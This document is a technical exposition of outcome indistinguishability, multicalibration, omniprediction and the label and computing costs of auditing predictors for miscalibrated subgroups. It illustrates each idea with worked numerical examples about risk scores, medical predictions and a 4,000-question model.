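Computing power limits an auditor's search for a miscalibrated group, and so does what the model's owner discloses. A company might hand over old cases with the model's predictions, let the auditor run the model on any case, or release the code. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) worked out which tests each kind of access makes possible. They concluded that auditors of the risk scores courts use should at least be able to query the model.

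### Real and simulated outcomes

Anyone who has a predictor p can use it to simulate outcomes. For each case x, the simulated outcome ỹ is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. If the predictor gives the right probabilities, the simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones.

To tell the two apart, a distinguisher takes a case with a real or simulated outcome and outputs 1 or 0. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability, with tolerance ε, if

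| Pr( A(x, y; p) = 1 ) − Pr( A(x, ỹ; p) = 1 ) | ≤ ε, for every allowed distinguisher A.

The p after the semicolon stands for whatever the auditor can see of the predictor. The left-hand side is A's advantage.

The model states 70% confidence on all 4,000 questions. A distinguisher that outputs 1 for a right answer on English law does so on 22.5% of all questions with real outcomes and 17.5% with simulated outcomes, so its advantage on one question is 5 percentage points. On 1,000 questions, an auditor would expect 225 ones instead of 175, a difference of about four standard errors. Even a small ε can therefore leave room for errors that a real audit would catch.

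The older tests of weather forecasters were meant to pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, but a distinguisher has no output that counts as passing. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a distinguisher that compares outcome rates in two groups and outputs 1 more often the closer they are. If the real rates are far apart, it will rarely output 1 on real data, and it must output 1 just as rarely on outcomes drawn from a good predictor's probabilities.

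Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) note in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that if the auditor could use every conceivable distinguisher, the largest advantage would equal the predictor's average distance from the true probabilities. For the 4,000 questions, this advantage is 20 percentage points. The best distinguisher outputs 1 for right answers in the two strong cells and for wrong answers in the two weak ones, which happens 70% of the time in reality and 50% of the time in simulation.

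When a distinguisher has limited computing power, its largest advantage can be far smaller than that distance. Dwork and colleagues imagine a world in which half of all people are certain to have outcome 1 and the rest are certain to have outcome 0, but no efficient computation can tell who is who. A predictor that gives everyone 50% is then wrong by 50 percentage points for every person, yet no efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage. Dwork and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore build a model that withstands very powerful scrutiny, but that the model may still be wrong in ways no efficient inspection can detect.

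An auditor may also restrict the distinguishers on purpose. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise obstructions. An overall error of 1% could consist entirely of missed pedestrians, so they would rather test for serious errors. They might prefer a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest distinguisher advantage of 0.01 to one for which both figures are about 0.1.

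### A medical board with four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the kinds of access with a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes. It may have

1. no access to the program, only the files and outcomes;
2. sample access, which adds the program's prediction for each of those patients;
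3. oracle access, which lets the board query the program about any other patient, real or invented;
4. code access, which lets it read the program itself.

Seeing the predictions already makes a large difference. Suppose every patient's true chance is 50%, but the program gives each patient either 0% or 100%, in a pattern unrelated to anything in the files. Without the predictions, both the simulated and the real outcomes look like coin tosses. With the predictions, the board can check whether each outcome matches its prediction, which always happens in the simulation but only half the time in reality.

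### Turning a distinguisher into a subgroup

With no access, outcome indistinguishability is essentially multiaccuracy. For any subgroup c, let a distinguisher output 1 when the case belongs to c and has outcome 1. Its advantage is

Pr( c(x) = 1 ) · | E( y − p(x) | c(x) = 1 ) |,

the size of the group times its average error. For English law this is 0.25 × 0.20, the 5 points found above. If every group in C makes up at least a share γ of the population, a predictor that passes these distinguishers with ε = αγ is multiaccurate on C with tolerance α.

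To go the other way, take any distinguisher A that sees only the case and the outcome. Let c₁ contain the cases for which A outputs 1 when the outcome is 1, and c₀ those for which it outputs 1 when the outcome is 0. Then A's advantage is

| E( (y − p(x)) · (c₁(x) − c₀(x)) ) |,

which is at most the sum of the average errors on the two groups. If the board's distinguisher outputs 1 for smokers who died and non-smokers who survived, for example, the two groups are the smokers and the non-smokers. A predictor that is accurate on average to within ε/2 on both will pass.

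Under the same translation, sample access corresponds to multicalibration, because the distinguisher now also receives the predicted value. For a subgroup c and a value v, it outputs 1 when the case is in c, has prediction v and has outcome 1. In the other direction, each distinguisher yields one pair of groups for every value. Recognising a group takes about as much computing as running its distinguisher, so auditors with more powerful tests in effect check a richer class of groups.

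The tolerances, however, are very different. With predictions rounded to m values, the proof needs a distinguisher's advantage of ε = α²γ/m to guarantee multicalibration with tolerance α. If α is 10 percentage points, groups make up at least 5% of the population (γ = 0.05) and predictions take ten values, ε is 0.00005. A certificate that reports ε can therefore look much stricter than it is.

### How large a predictor must be to pass

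Dwork and colleagues extend the multicalibration algorithm to build a predictor that passes. Their version corrects the predictions whenever it finds a distinguisher with an advantage above ε. Each correction lowers the average squared error by at least 3ε²/4, so if every prediction starts at 50%, the algorithm needs at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 for ε = 0.1.

Let s be the size of the largest distinguisher, measured in logic gates, q the number of queries it makes, and d the number of bits that describe a case. The construction gives predictors of the following sizes, however complicated the true probabilities are:

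| Access | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|
| None, or sample | O( s/ε² ) |
| Oracle | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

The last row applies to distinguishers whose size may grow as a fixed power of the length of the code and of d.

Without queries, each correction adds two copies of a distinguisher and a little arithmetic, at most 3s gates, so 33 corrections add at most about 100s gates. With queries, the distinguisher queries the current predictor q times, so each correction must include 2q further copies of the whole predictor. If q = 10, the size grows about 21-fold with each correction, and after 33 corrections the bound on size exceeds 10⁴³ times s.

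No construction can avoid such growth in general if a common belief about counting problems is right. In a network of n people, a k-clique is a set of k people who all know each other. Theorists believe that counting k-cliques takes a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k. But the count is easy for someone who can ask, for each person, how many (k − 1)-cliques there are among that person's acquaintances. They add the n answers and divide by k, because each k-clique is counted once for every member.

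Dwork and colleagues use this to build a population in which each case is a network together with a number j, and the outcome is a single bit computed from the number of j-cliques. An auditor who receives a case can query the predictor about (j − 1)-cliques and use the answers to check the outcome. A predictor that passes at every j must be right about the smallest cliques, then the next size, and so on up to k. Its running time must therefore grow as n to a power proportional to k, although each test takes only about n³ steps. (The full proof also handles predictors that are occasionally wrong.) The tolerance is 1/(100k), so it does not shrink as the networks grow. The bound also applies when the auditor has the predictor's code, because the auditor can use the code to run the queries.

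### Do auditors need to query the model?

Dwork and colleagues present this result as scientific grounds for giving auditors oracle access instead of only historical predictions. Together, the two bounds show that some fairly small predictor passes every sample-access test of a given size, but that in the clique population no predictor that small passes every query test of the same size. So some predictor would satisfy every auditor limited to sample access and tests of that size, but an auditor who could query it could expose it.

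The theorem proves that queries can matter, but only for an artificial population. In that population, the auditor can check the outcome of one case because a formula derives it from the right answers about other cases. Nobody has such a formula for reoffending or survival, and the theorem is no evidence that ordinary risk scores contain errors of this kind.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a limit on what queries add. Suppose the auditor makes all the queries first, keeps a t-bit summary, then loses access to the model and examines the sampled cases with their predictions. Some sample-access distinguisher of the same size does just as well, because it can have the right summary built in. Queries can therefore give an advantage in principle only if the auditor chooses them after seeing a case. Queries made beforehand may still save work, since without them the auditor might have to try all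 2ᵗ possible summaries.

A more ordinary argument for query access is that an auditor who receives a file of historical predictions depends on the owner's choice of cases and has to trust that the predictions came from the model now in use. With query access, the auditor can draw a fresh sample of patients with known outcomes and get the predictions directly from the model. The theory counts this only as sample access, but in practice it requires permission to query. The lower bound already holds with queries alone, so it is not a separate argument for demanding the code.

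### Decisions for many users at once

People who use a forecast want to know whether they can safely act on it. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true probability of rain should carry an umbrella whenever it is at least 10%. A person planning a garden party has different losses and needs a different threshold, but both want to rely on the same forecast.

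An omnipredictor makes this possible for a whole family of loss functions. Let ℓ(y, a) be the cost of action a when the outcome is y, and let k(v) be the action with the lowest expected cost if the outcome is 1 with probability v. Omniprediction requires

E ℓ( y, k(p(x)) ) ≤ E ℓ( y, c(x) ) + ε, for every loss ℓ in the family and every decision rule c in C.

Each user has their own k, but p stays the same, and the developer does not need to know anyone's costs when training it. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) derives the guarantee by moving to the simulated world and back:

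1. In the simulated world p(x) is the true probability, so k(p(x)) costs no more on average than c(x).
2. Following the predictor costs about the same in both worlds. The cost depends only on the prediction and the outcome, and calibration makes these two look alike in reality and simulation.
3. Following the rule c also costs about the same in both worlds. The difference is E( (y − p(x)) · (ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x))) ). If there are only two actions, the last factor has one value on the group c and another off it, so multiaccuracy on c and on the whole population keeps the difference small.

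So the loss of k(p(x)) in reality is also at most slightly higher than that of c(x). *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) adds the converse that requiring losses to look the same in both worlds is equivalent in power to calibration plus multiaccuracy. That requirement is stronger than omniprediction.

Suppose that, for the 4,000 questions, having a person check an answer costs $4, a check always finds a mistake, and each uncaught mistake costs $10. Checking an answer then saves money on average if its probability of being right is below 60%.

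| Policy | Answers checked | Mistakes missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the constant 70% (check nothing) | 0 | 1,200 | $12,000 |
| Check all English answers | 2,000 | 600 | $14,000 |
| Check English medicine | 1,000 | 700 | $11,000 |
| Follow the predictor that gives each cell its own accuracy | 2,000 | 200 | $10,000 |

The constant prediction is calibrated and is multiaccurate on the single attributes. As the theorem implies, no rule that uses one attribute does better, but a rule based on a pair does. A developer who adds the pairs to C gets the predictor in the last row, which beats every rule in the class. If the price of a check falls to $2, users only have to raise their threshold to 80%. The guarantee compares the predictor only with the rules in C, so its strength depends on how good those rules are.

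### Multiaccuracy with calibration added

The argument used calibration on the whole population and multiaccuracy on the groups, but never full multicalibration. Multiaccuracy alone would not have been enough. Consider four equally common types of case and a group that contains the first three:

| Type | True outcome | Prediction | In the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | yes |
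| 3 | 0 | 100% | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | no |

The average prediction equals the average outcome in the group, outside it and overall. But the outcome is 1 in half the cases predicted at 100% and in half of those predicted at 0%, so the predictions carry no information about the outcome, and relabelling them cannot change that. By contrast, guessing 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else is right three quarters of the time.

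*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this failure is possible only when the best rule in C is right at most 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, a multiaccurate predictor may still be useless. If the best rule is right 90% of the time, guessing 1 whenever the predictor is above one half is right at least 80% of the time.

If the predictor is also calibrated, guesses made from it in this way are right with probability 1/2 + E| p(x) − 1/2 |, which is the highest accuracy possible in the simulated world. By multiaccuracy, each rule in C is right equally often in the real and simulated worlds, so no rule in C can be more accurate than these guesses. In the table, a calibrated predictor could give 2/3 to the whole group and 0 to type 4, and guesses based on it would be right three quarters of the time.

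Adding calibration to multiaccuracy takes little extra computation. Casacuberta and colleagues count how often a training algorithm must call a weak agnostic learner that returns rules of correlation β. Multiaccuracy takes on the order of 1/β² calls, with or without calibration, while multicalibration with tolerance τ takes on the order of 1/(τ²β⁴). With both parameters at 0.1, that is about a hundred calls for multiaccuracy and a million for multicalibration, ignoring constants. Developers can also get multiaccuracy and calibration together with standard regression and calibration software.

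What they give up is calibration inside the groups. In the next example all four combinations of group and prediction are equally common, and the entries are the true frequencies:

| Prediction | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This predictor is perfectly calibrated overall and perfectly multiaccurate, yet it is off by 10 points in every combination of group and predicted risk. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 35% would wrongly turn away the patients in group B whose true risk is 40%. A multicalibration audit would catch the error.

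Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, propose a series of conditions in between. Degree k requires

E( c(x) · p(x)ʲ · (y − p(x)) ) ≈ 0, for every c in C and every j from 0 to k − 1.

Degree 1 is multiaccuracy. Degree 2 rules out overconfidence within groups, because the predictions in a group cannot vary more than the true probabilities do. If p* is the true probability and E is the average over one group, the condition for j = 1 makes E(p²) equal to E(p·p*), which is at most √( E(p²) · E(p*²) ) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Hence E(p²) ≤ E(p*²), and since the means agree, the variance of p is no larger than that of p*. In group B the predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the true probabilities only 10, so the predictor fails the degree 2 condition. But the violation is only 0.01 when averaged over the whole population, and an auditor with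 a looser tolerance would miss it.

Aiming for a low degree saves the most labelled cases when there are many possible outcomes. For a question with five options, the upper bound on the number of labelled cases needed grows like 1/α⁴ if the developer aims for a low degree directly, but like 1/α²⁴ if they get the same guarantee through full multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues also found a difference in a semi-synthetic experiment with two outcomes and a few thousand cases.

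### When two good models disagree

Two calibrated models can predict very different risks for the same patient because, as Gopalan and Hu note, each is right on average over its own set of similar-looking cases. But an auditor can also select the patients for whom one model predicts a much higher risk than the other, as Dawid selected days in his agreement theorem.

Roth and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for finite data. Suppose two hospitals' models differ by more than 20 points on 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and the first model gives the higher risk for 600 of them. For those 600, the first model predicts an average risk of 65% and the second predicts 35%. If 240 of the 600 (40%) have the disease, the first model's average is 25 points too high and the second's is 5 points too low. Lowering the first model's predictions for these patients by 25 points reduces its mean squared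 error over all 10,000 patients by 0.06 × 0.25², or about 0.004.

The hospitals can then look for the next disagreement. If the models differ by more than ε on a share α of patients, one model's predictions are higher on at least half of those patients. On that half, at least one model is off by ε/2 or more on average. Correcting that model on these patients lowers its squared error by at least αε²/8. The two squared errors total at most 2, so the process ends after at most 16/(αε²) corrections, given enough data to estimate each average. Both models end at least as accurate as they began and differ by more than ε on less than a share α of patients.

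When equally accurate models give many people very different scores, the data can refute at least one of the models. This weakens a common complaint about individual probabilities, that nothing in the data can settle which of these models to use. The procedure gives no guarantee for a particular patient, who may still be among the few on whom the models differ.

Two models can also agree on probabilities that are wrong. In the world of hidden certainties, two models that give everyone 50% agree perfectly but are wrong about everyone. Richer data may also later refute the agreed probabilities. Dwork and colleagues handle this by resuming their algorithm from the existing predictor, with new distinguishers that use the richer data. Whenever an added distinguisher exposes a large error, the algorithm moves the predictor closer to the true probabilities, so this can happen only a limited number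 of times.

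## 2020–2026: labels and computing that a subgroup audit needs

An auditor can get predictions by querying a model, but the outcomes, or labels, must come from elsewhere. A hospital must follow patients for five years to learn who survived, and an expert must mark a language model's answers. The number of labels an audit needs depends on the admissible class, the tolerance and the smallest group. Since 2020, theorists have worked out much of how it depends on them. They have also found that one common measure of error can take too much computing to calculate, and that no finite amount of data is enough to estimate another.

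### A list fixed in advance

Take a finite list of groups and a predictor with a finite set of values. Call the cases in one group that receive one predicted value a cell. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a cell has n independent labelled cases,

Pr( the observed frequency is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

With k cells, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, however much the groups overlap. This step is called a union bound. Setting 2k·exp(−2nε²) equal to the permitted risk δ and solving for n gives the number of labels for each cell:

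n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

The next table uses a tolerance of 5 points (ε = 0.05), a 5% risk of any error (δ = 0.05) and ten predicted values.

| Groups | Cells | Labels per cell | Total if the smallest cell holds 1% of cases | Total if it holds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,200 | 120,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 260,000 | 2.6 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 4,000 | 400,000 | 4 million |

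The totals assume that the auditor labels a random sample, and they should be slightly larger because the number of cases that land in the smallest cell varies by chance. The rarity of the smallest cell affects the total far more than the number of groups does. Making that cell ten times rarer multiplies the total by ten, while multiplying the number of groups by a thousand adds only about 1,400 labels per cell. Halving the tolerance quadruples every figure.

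Hoeffding's inequality is cautious. For a single cell it asks for 738 labels, while the normal approximation would ask for about 385. But no sharper inequality can remove the cost of rare cells. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, considered groups that make up at least a share γ of the population, and ranges of predictions that cover at least a share ψ of the group. They proved that the number of random labelled cases must be at least of the order of

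ln(1/δ) / (ε²γψ).

The reason is that only about one case in 1/(γψ) lands in the smallest cell, and that cell needs about 1/ε² of them.

They also proved an upper bound with the same dependence on ε, γ and ψ, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of groups. The original analysis by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had a factor of 1/(ε³(γψ)^(3/2)). With γ and ψ both 10% and a tolerance ε of 5 points, this factor falls from 8 million to 40,000, before constants and logarithms.

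### Infinite classes

Kearns and colleagues searched all groups defined by a weighted sum of 18 features. There are infinitely many ways to choose the weights, but on a finite sample many of them select the same cases, so the auditor only has to count the distinct selections.

The VC dimension d of a class of groups limits how many different subsets of the cases those groups can pick out. It is the size of the largest set of cases from which they can pick out every subset. For groups of the form "older than a", d is 1, because no such group contains the younger of two people without the older. For linear threshold groups on 18 features, d is 19. When n is at least d, the class can pick out at most (en/d)ᵈ subsets of n cases. For the 1,994 communities in the crime data, linear threshold groups can therefore pick out fewer than 10⁴⁷ of about 10⁶⁰⁰ possible subsets.

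The logarithm of this bound, d·ln(en/d), replaces ln k in the union bound, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as d/ε². For the crime data the logarithm is about 107, compared with 7 for a list of a thousand groups. With n = 1,994, the formula gives a margin of about 17 percentage points on a share of the whole population. A rigorous proof gives a wider margin because it must allow for the selections depending on the sample. Both margins are far wider than the 2.5 points of unfairness measured on those communities.

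### Building a multicalibrated predictor

A developer usually needs more labels than an auditor, because the developer has to find good predictions as well as check them. The results below use the worst group's size-weighted error, summed over all predicted values.

Without groups, the developer only has to estimate the overall average, which takes about 1/ε² labels. In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* showed that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.01, that is a million labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷ by the same measure.

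The lower bound comes from a population with about 1/ε types of case, whose true probabilities rise in small steps. A short list of groups ensures that a predictor can pass only if it is close to the truth on most of these types. Finding one type's probability to within about ε takes about 1/ε² labels, so doing this for most of the types takes about 1/ε³ labels.

This argument requires the list of groups to grow as ε shrinks, though very slowly. If the list is fixed at g groups, the developer can sort cases into at most 2ᵍ kinds by which groups they belong to, and predict each kind's average. That takes about 2ᵍ/ε² labels. With ten groups, this is fewer than 1/ε³ only when ε is below about 0.001.

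The matching upper bound uses an online forecaster like the ones that can pass calibration tests whatever the weather turns out to be. The developer runs the forecaster through the sample one case at a time and keeps every intermediate version. For each new case, the finished predictor uses one of these versions, chosen at random, so the same patient might get different scores on two visits.

Fixing a predictor's random choices can ruin its calibration, as Okoroafor illustrates with an example from Noarov and Roth. Two patients, a and b, are equally common, and a always has outcome 0 while b always has outcome 1. The predictor gives a a risk of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for b. It is perfectly calibrated, because b makes up a third of the cases predicted at 1/3 and two thirds of those predicted at 2/3. But any fixed assignment of these two values has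 a calibration error of at least 1/6, and giving each patient their average score, 4/9 for a and 5/9 for b, has an error of 4/9.

Noarov and Roth (2026) avoided the problem by training a different predictor, using about 1/ε³ + ln(number of groups)/ε² labels. Their algorithm still has to go through the groups one by one.

Okoroafor's October 2026 paper covers classes that are too large to list. The developer can access the class only through an empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle, a procedure that takes cases with positive or negative weights and returns the group that fits them best. The algorithm needs about d/ε³ labels and can produce a predictor with fixed scores. A developer who could search a finite list approximating the whole class would need only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² labels. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels with the oracle versus 11,000 with the list, ignoring constants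 and logarithms. The algorithm also makes about d/ε⁶ calls to the oracle, or 100 million in this example, so it is far from practical.

Okoroafor proves that some classes require the extra labels, at least when d is between about 1/ε and a fixed power of 1/ε. In these classes, a few groups contain the information the developer needs, but they are hidden among an enormous number of random decoys. For any weights the developer could choose without already knowing the answer, some decoy fits at least as well as the useful groups, so the oracle never returns a useful one. The developer therefore has to get the information from labels. This result does not apply to a class whose full description the developer can read.

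### Checking someone else's predictor

A regulator or customer starts with a finished predictor and wants to know its error. Write the error of group c at value v as

b(c, v) = E( c(x) · 1{p(x) = v} · (v − y) ).

The ordinary and swap multicalibration errors combine these numbers in different orders:

ordinary = max over c of Σ over v of | b(c, v) |,

swap = Σ over v of max over c of | b(c, v) |.

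The ordinary error uses one group for all the predicted values, while the swap error may use a different group for each.

Suppose a risk score takes ten values and C consists of ten clinics of equal size. Each clinic's patients are spread evenly over the ten values, so each combination of clinic and value holds 1% of all patients. The first clinic's predictions are off by 20 points at the first value only, the second clinic's at the second value only, and so on. Each of these ten errors contributes 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. The ordinary error is 0.002 because each clinic has only one of them, while the swap error is the sum of all ten, 0.02.

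If the swap error is small, the ordinary error is also small. At each predicted value, a group's error is no larger than the largest error of any group at that value, so the group's total error cannot exceed the swap error. The swap error is at most m times the ordinary error, where m is the number of predicted values, and the clinics reach this limit.

An auditor with an ERM oracle can easily estimate the swap error. For each predicted value v, the auditor gives every case predicted at v the weight v − y and every other case the weight 0. One call finds the group with the largest positive total, and a second call with the signs reversed finds the group with the most negative total. A predictor with 100 values therefore needs 200 calls.

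The ordinary error adds the sizes of a group's errors at each predicted value. A group may be overpredicted at 30% and underpredicted at 70%, so the auditor has to reverse the sign at one of those values before calling the oracle, or the errors would cancel. The right signs depend on the group, which the auditor hasn't found yet. Trying every combination of signs for m predicted values takes 2ᵐ calls. Ten values take 1,024 calls, which is usually manageable, but a hundred take about 10³⁰.

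Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption about computing, no efficient method can avoid this difficulty in general. The ordinary error is NP-hard to approximate within some constant factor, even for classes that an ERM oracle can search in linear time. The proof encodes MAX-CUT, the hard problem of splitting a network's members into two teams with as many links as possible between the teams.

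Each member of the network becomes a predicted value. Each link becomes a set of cases whose true probability is halfway between its two members' values. The predictor gives some of these cases the lower value and equally many the higher value. Its errors on them have opposite signs, so they add up only if the auditor assigns opposite signs to the two values. If three members are all linked to each other, at most two of the three links can join members with opposite signs. Choosing the signs is the same as choosing the teams. Once the signs are fixed, finding the best group is trivial, because the class allows a separate decision for each link.

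In these examples, the swap error is a good guide to the ordinary error. With n members, the swap error is 1/(2n) whatever the links are, because each value can have its own group. The ordinary error is always between 1/(4n) and 1/(2n), because some split always cuts at least half the links. The theorem therefore does not prevent an auditor from roughly estimating the ordinary error of these predictors.

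Okoroafor also gives a rough estimate that works for every class with an ERM oracle. For m predicted values, the auditor tries fewer than 4m sign patterns, taken from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, and one of them always captures at least 1/√m of the total error. With 16 predicted values, 32 oracle calls give an estimate between a quarter of the ordinary error and all of it, apart from sampling error. Trying every pattern would take 65,536 calls.

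The swap error is easier to compute but takes more labels to estimate. Known methods need about md/ε² labels for the swap error and about (m + d)/ε² for the ordinary error. With m = 20 values, d = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is about 160,000 labels against 16,000. The best proven lower bounds are √(md)/ε² for the swap error and √d/ε² for the ordinary error, which leave room for improvement in both.

An auditor could therefore compute the swap error first and issue a certificate if it is small enough. If it is large, the predictor may still be acceptable, as in the clinic example. The oracle will already have found the worst group at each predicted value, so the auditor can take each of those groups and add up its errors over all values. The largest total is a lower bound on the ordinary error, again apart from sampling error.

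### How this fits with the 2018 equivalence

Auditing can be NP-hard even for a class that is easy to search. This is consistent with Kearns and colleagues' earlier result that auditing is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, because that result concerns a different task. Their audits compared a single rate per group, which leaves only one sign to choose. The auditor also only had to find some unfair group whenever a sufficiently unfair one exists, not measure the worst unfairness precisely.

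An auditor with an ERM oracle can still detect a multicalibration violation efficiently, even when no efficient method can compute its total size to within a few percent. When the ordinary error is ε, some group must have an error of at least ε/m at some predicted value. Given enough labels, the search for the swap error will find an error at least that large.

Building a multicalibrated predictor can therefore be easier than measuring the error of an existing one. A developer can use the Hadamard patterns and keep improving the predictor until the estimated error, even multiplied by √m, is within the tolerance. This needs more labels, but the developer never has to know the exact error. The regulator cannot improve the predictor and has to measure the error it already has.

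### Distances that no sample can reveal

In general, no finite sample can determine how far the predictions would have to move to become perfectly multicalibrated, even with only two groups, though an auditor might prefer to report this distance. Derhake, Devic and colleagues prove this result in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (2026).

One example has three equally common types of case, with true probabilities of 80%, 20% and 80% + α. The first group contains types 1 and 2, and the second contains types 2 and 3. The predictor assigns 50% to every case.

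If α is zero, the predictor is calibrated on both groups, so its distance from the nearest multicalibrated predictor is zero. If α is positive but tiny, the only calibrated predictors on the first group are the truth and a constant 50%, and on the second group they are the truth and a constant 50% + α/2. A predictor that is calibrated on both groups must give type 2 a single value, and only the truth does so. The nearest multicalibrated predictor is therefore the truth, which is more than 30 points away on average.

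Distinguishing 80% from 80.1% would take well over a million labelled cases, and for any sample size, some α is too small to detect. The usual errors do not jump like this. The predictor is off by only α/2 on the second group, so an auditor with any positive tolerance can still certify it when α is small enough.

An auditor can avoid the jump by measuring the distance to calibration separately for each group and taking the worst. But a small result then no longer means that a multicalibrated predictor is nearby. With α = 10 points, the worst group's distance, weighted by its size, is about 3 points, while the nearest predictor that is calibrated on both groups is 33 points away.

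Derhake and colleagues propose also requiring calibration on all intersections of the groups. In the example, this separates the three types and gives a distance of 30 points when α is zero. The distance then changes gradually as α grows. In the 4,000-question example, the constant 70% has a distance of zero if the class contains only the four single-attribute groups. Adding their intersections, the four pairs, raises the distance to 20 points.

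However, intersections quickly become too numerous. With 40 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a trillion possible profiles. Suppose all are equally common and the predictor always says 50%. The distance is zero if every profile's true probability is 50%, but 50 points if half the profiles always have outcome 1 and the rest always have outcome 0. The auditor cannot tell which is true until some profile comes up twice, which typically takes about a million cases, and each further pair of attributes doubles that number. Derhake and colleagues can roughly estimate the distance from a moderate sample when the groups have only a few intersections, all reasonably common.

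They suggest that collecting several independent outcomes for the same case could help, for example by asking several doctors whether an X-ray shows a broken bone. Two different answers for one profile would be enough to rule out the world of certainties. But some outcomes, such as whether a patient survives, can be observed only once for each case.

### Hard searches and softer groups

Assumptions about the data do not always make it easier to find a bad group. Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied audits of acceptance rates on groups defined by halfspaces (linear thresholds). They found that the search can be computationally hard even when the features follow a Gaussian distribution, according to Ajarra and Basu's *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026).

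An auditor can also search for miscalibrated groups by predicting the model's losses. Okoroafor reports that Gollakota and colleagues (2025) proved that predicting these losses better than the model itself does is equivalent to auditing it for multicalibration. In the example of the 4,000 questions, the model's 70% confidence implies an average squared error of 0.21 on every kind of question, but the actual figure is 0.13 for English law and 0.29 for English medicine. A second model that learned to predict these losses would have found groups on which the first is miscalibrated. An auditor can therefore train an ordinary regression on a model's losses and look at where its predictions differ from the losses implied by the model's confidence.

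With more than two possible outcomes, the predictions themselves define a huge number of groups. Consider an image classifier with four labels and four equally common types of image:

| Type | Predicted cat, dog, car, truck | True frequencies | Predicted animal | True animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20%, 20%, 30%, 30% | 10%, 10%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 20%, 40%, 30%, 10% | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 60% | 60% |
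| 3 | 40%, 20%, 10%, 30% | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each label is perfectly calibrated on its own. For example, cats appear in 20% of the images to which the classifier assigns a 20% probability of "cat". But adding the probabilities for cats and dogs gives a badly miscalibrated forecast of whether the image shows an animal.

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, studied how to audit the total probability a model assigns to each subset of k labels. Checking the whole list of probabilities requires a number of labelled cases that grows exponentially with k. An auditor who selects the images for which the predicted probability of some subset exceeds a threshold faces a search as hard as agnostically learning halfspaces.

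They avoid the sharp threshold by using weights that rise gradually with the predicted probability, much as defensive forecasting restricts gamblers to continuous stakes. The time and data needed grow as k to a power of order 1/α, where α is the tolerance. This is polynomial in k for a fixed tolerance, but very large for a thousand labels and a tolerance of a few percentage points. They also show, under standard assumptions, that no algorithm can be polynomial in both k and 1/α.

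### Choosing which cases to label

The earlier totals assumed that the auditor labels cases at random. If predictions and group membership are available before the outcomes, the auditor can legitimately use them to choose which cases to label. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and has ten equally common predicted values. Each value within the group accounts for 0.5% of all cases and needs about 1,200 labels, so a random sample would need about 240,000 labels. An auditor who searches the same number of unlabelled cases and labels only about 1,200 for each value needs about 12,000.

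In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) choose each query based on earlier answers. They audit statistical parity, which compares how often a model gives different groups a positive decision. Their method learns how the model's decisions compare across groups instead of reconstructing the whole model, so the owner reveals less about how the model works. They obtain similar bounds when the owner falsifies some answers to hide a disparity, as long as each answer is false with a probability below one half.

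For comparisons of a given complexity, the query bound grows at most as 1/ε, whereas estimating a rate from random cases takes about 1/ε² queries. Calibration audits cannot expect the same saving, because a patient's outcome is usually uncertain even given everything in the file, while a single query shows what a deterministic model decides for a case. Distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 75% takes hundreds of outcomes, however well the auditor chooses the cases.

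### When the model changes

Owners often want to update a model during or after an audit. One earlier safeguard required the new model to agree with the old one on all the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu point out that this can leave the owner with essentially the same model. In their approach, the owner names the class of models the update will come from, and the auditor looks for members of that class with the same statistical parity as the audited model. They prove that the auditor can always do this for a finite class, but may be unable to find every such model in an infinite one.

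The bound of Shabat and colleagues gives a similar guarantee for calibration. It holds for every predictor in a finite class at once, so it also covers an update that the developer chooses after seeing the audit sample. The auditor counts each possible version as a further set of cells. With a thousand groups, ten predicted values and a thousand versions, the formula requires about 4,000 labels per cell instead of 2,600. The smallest cell must be large enough under whichever version the developer picks.

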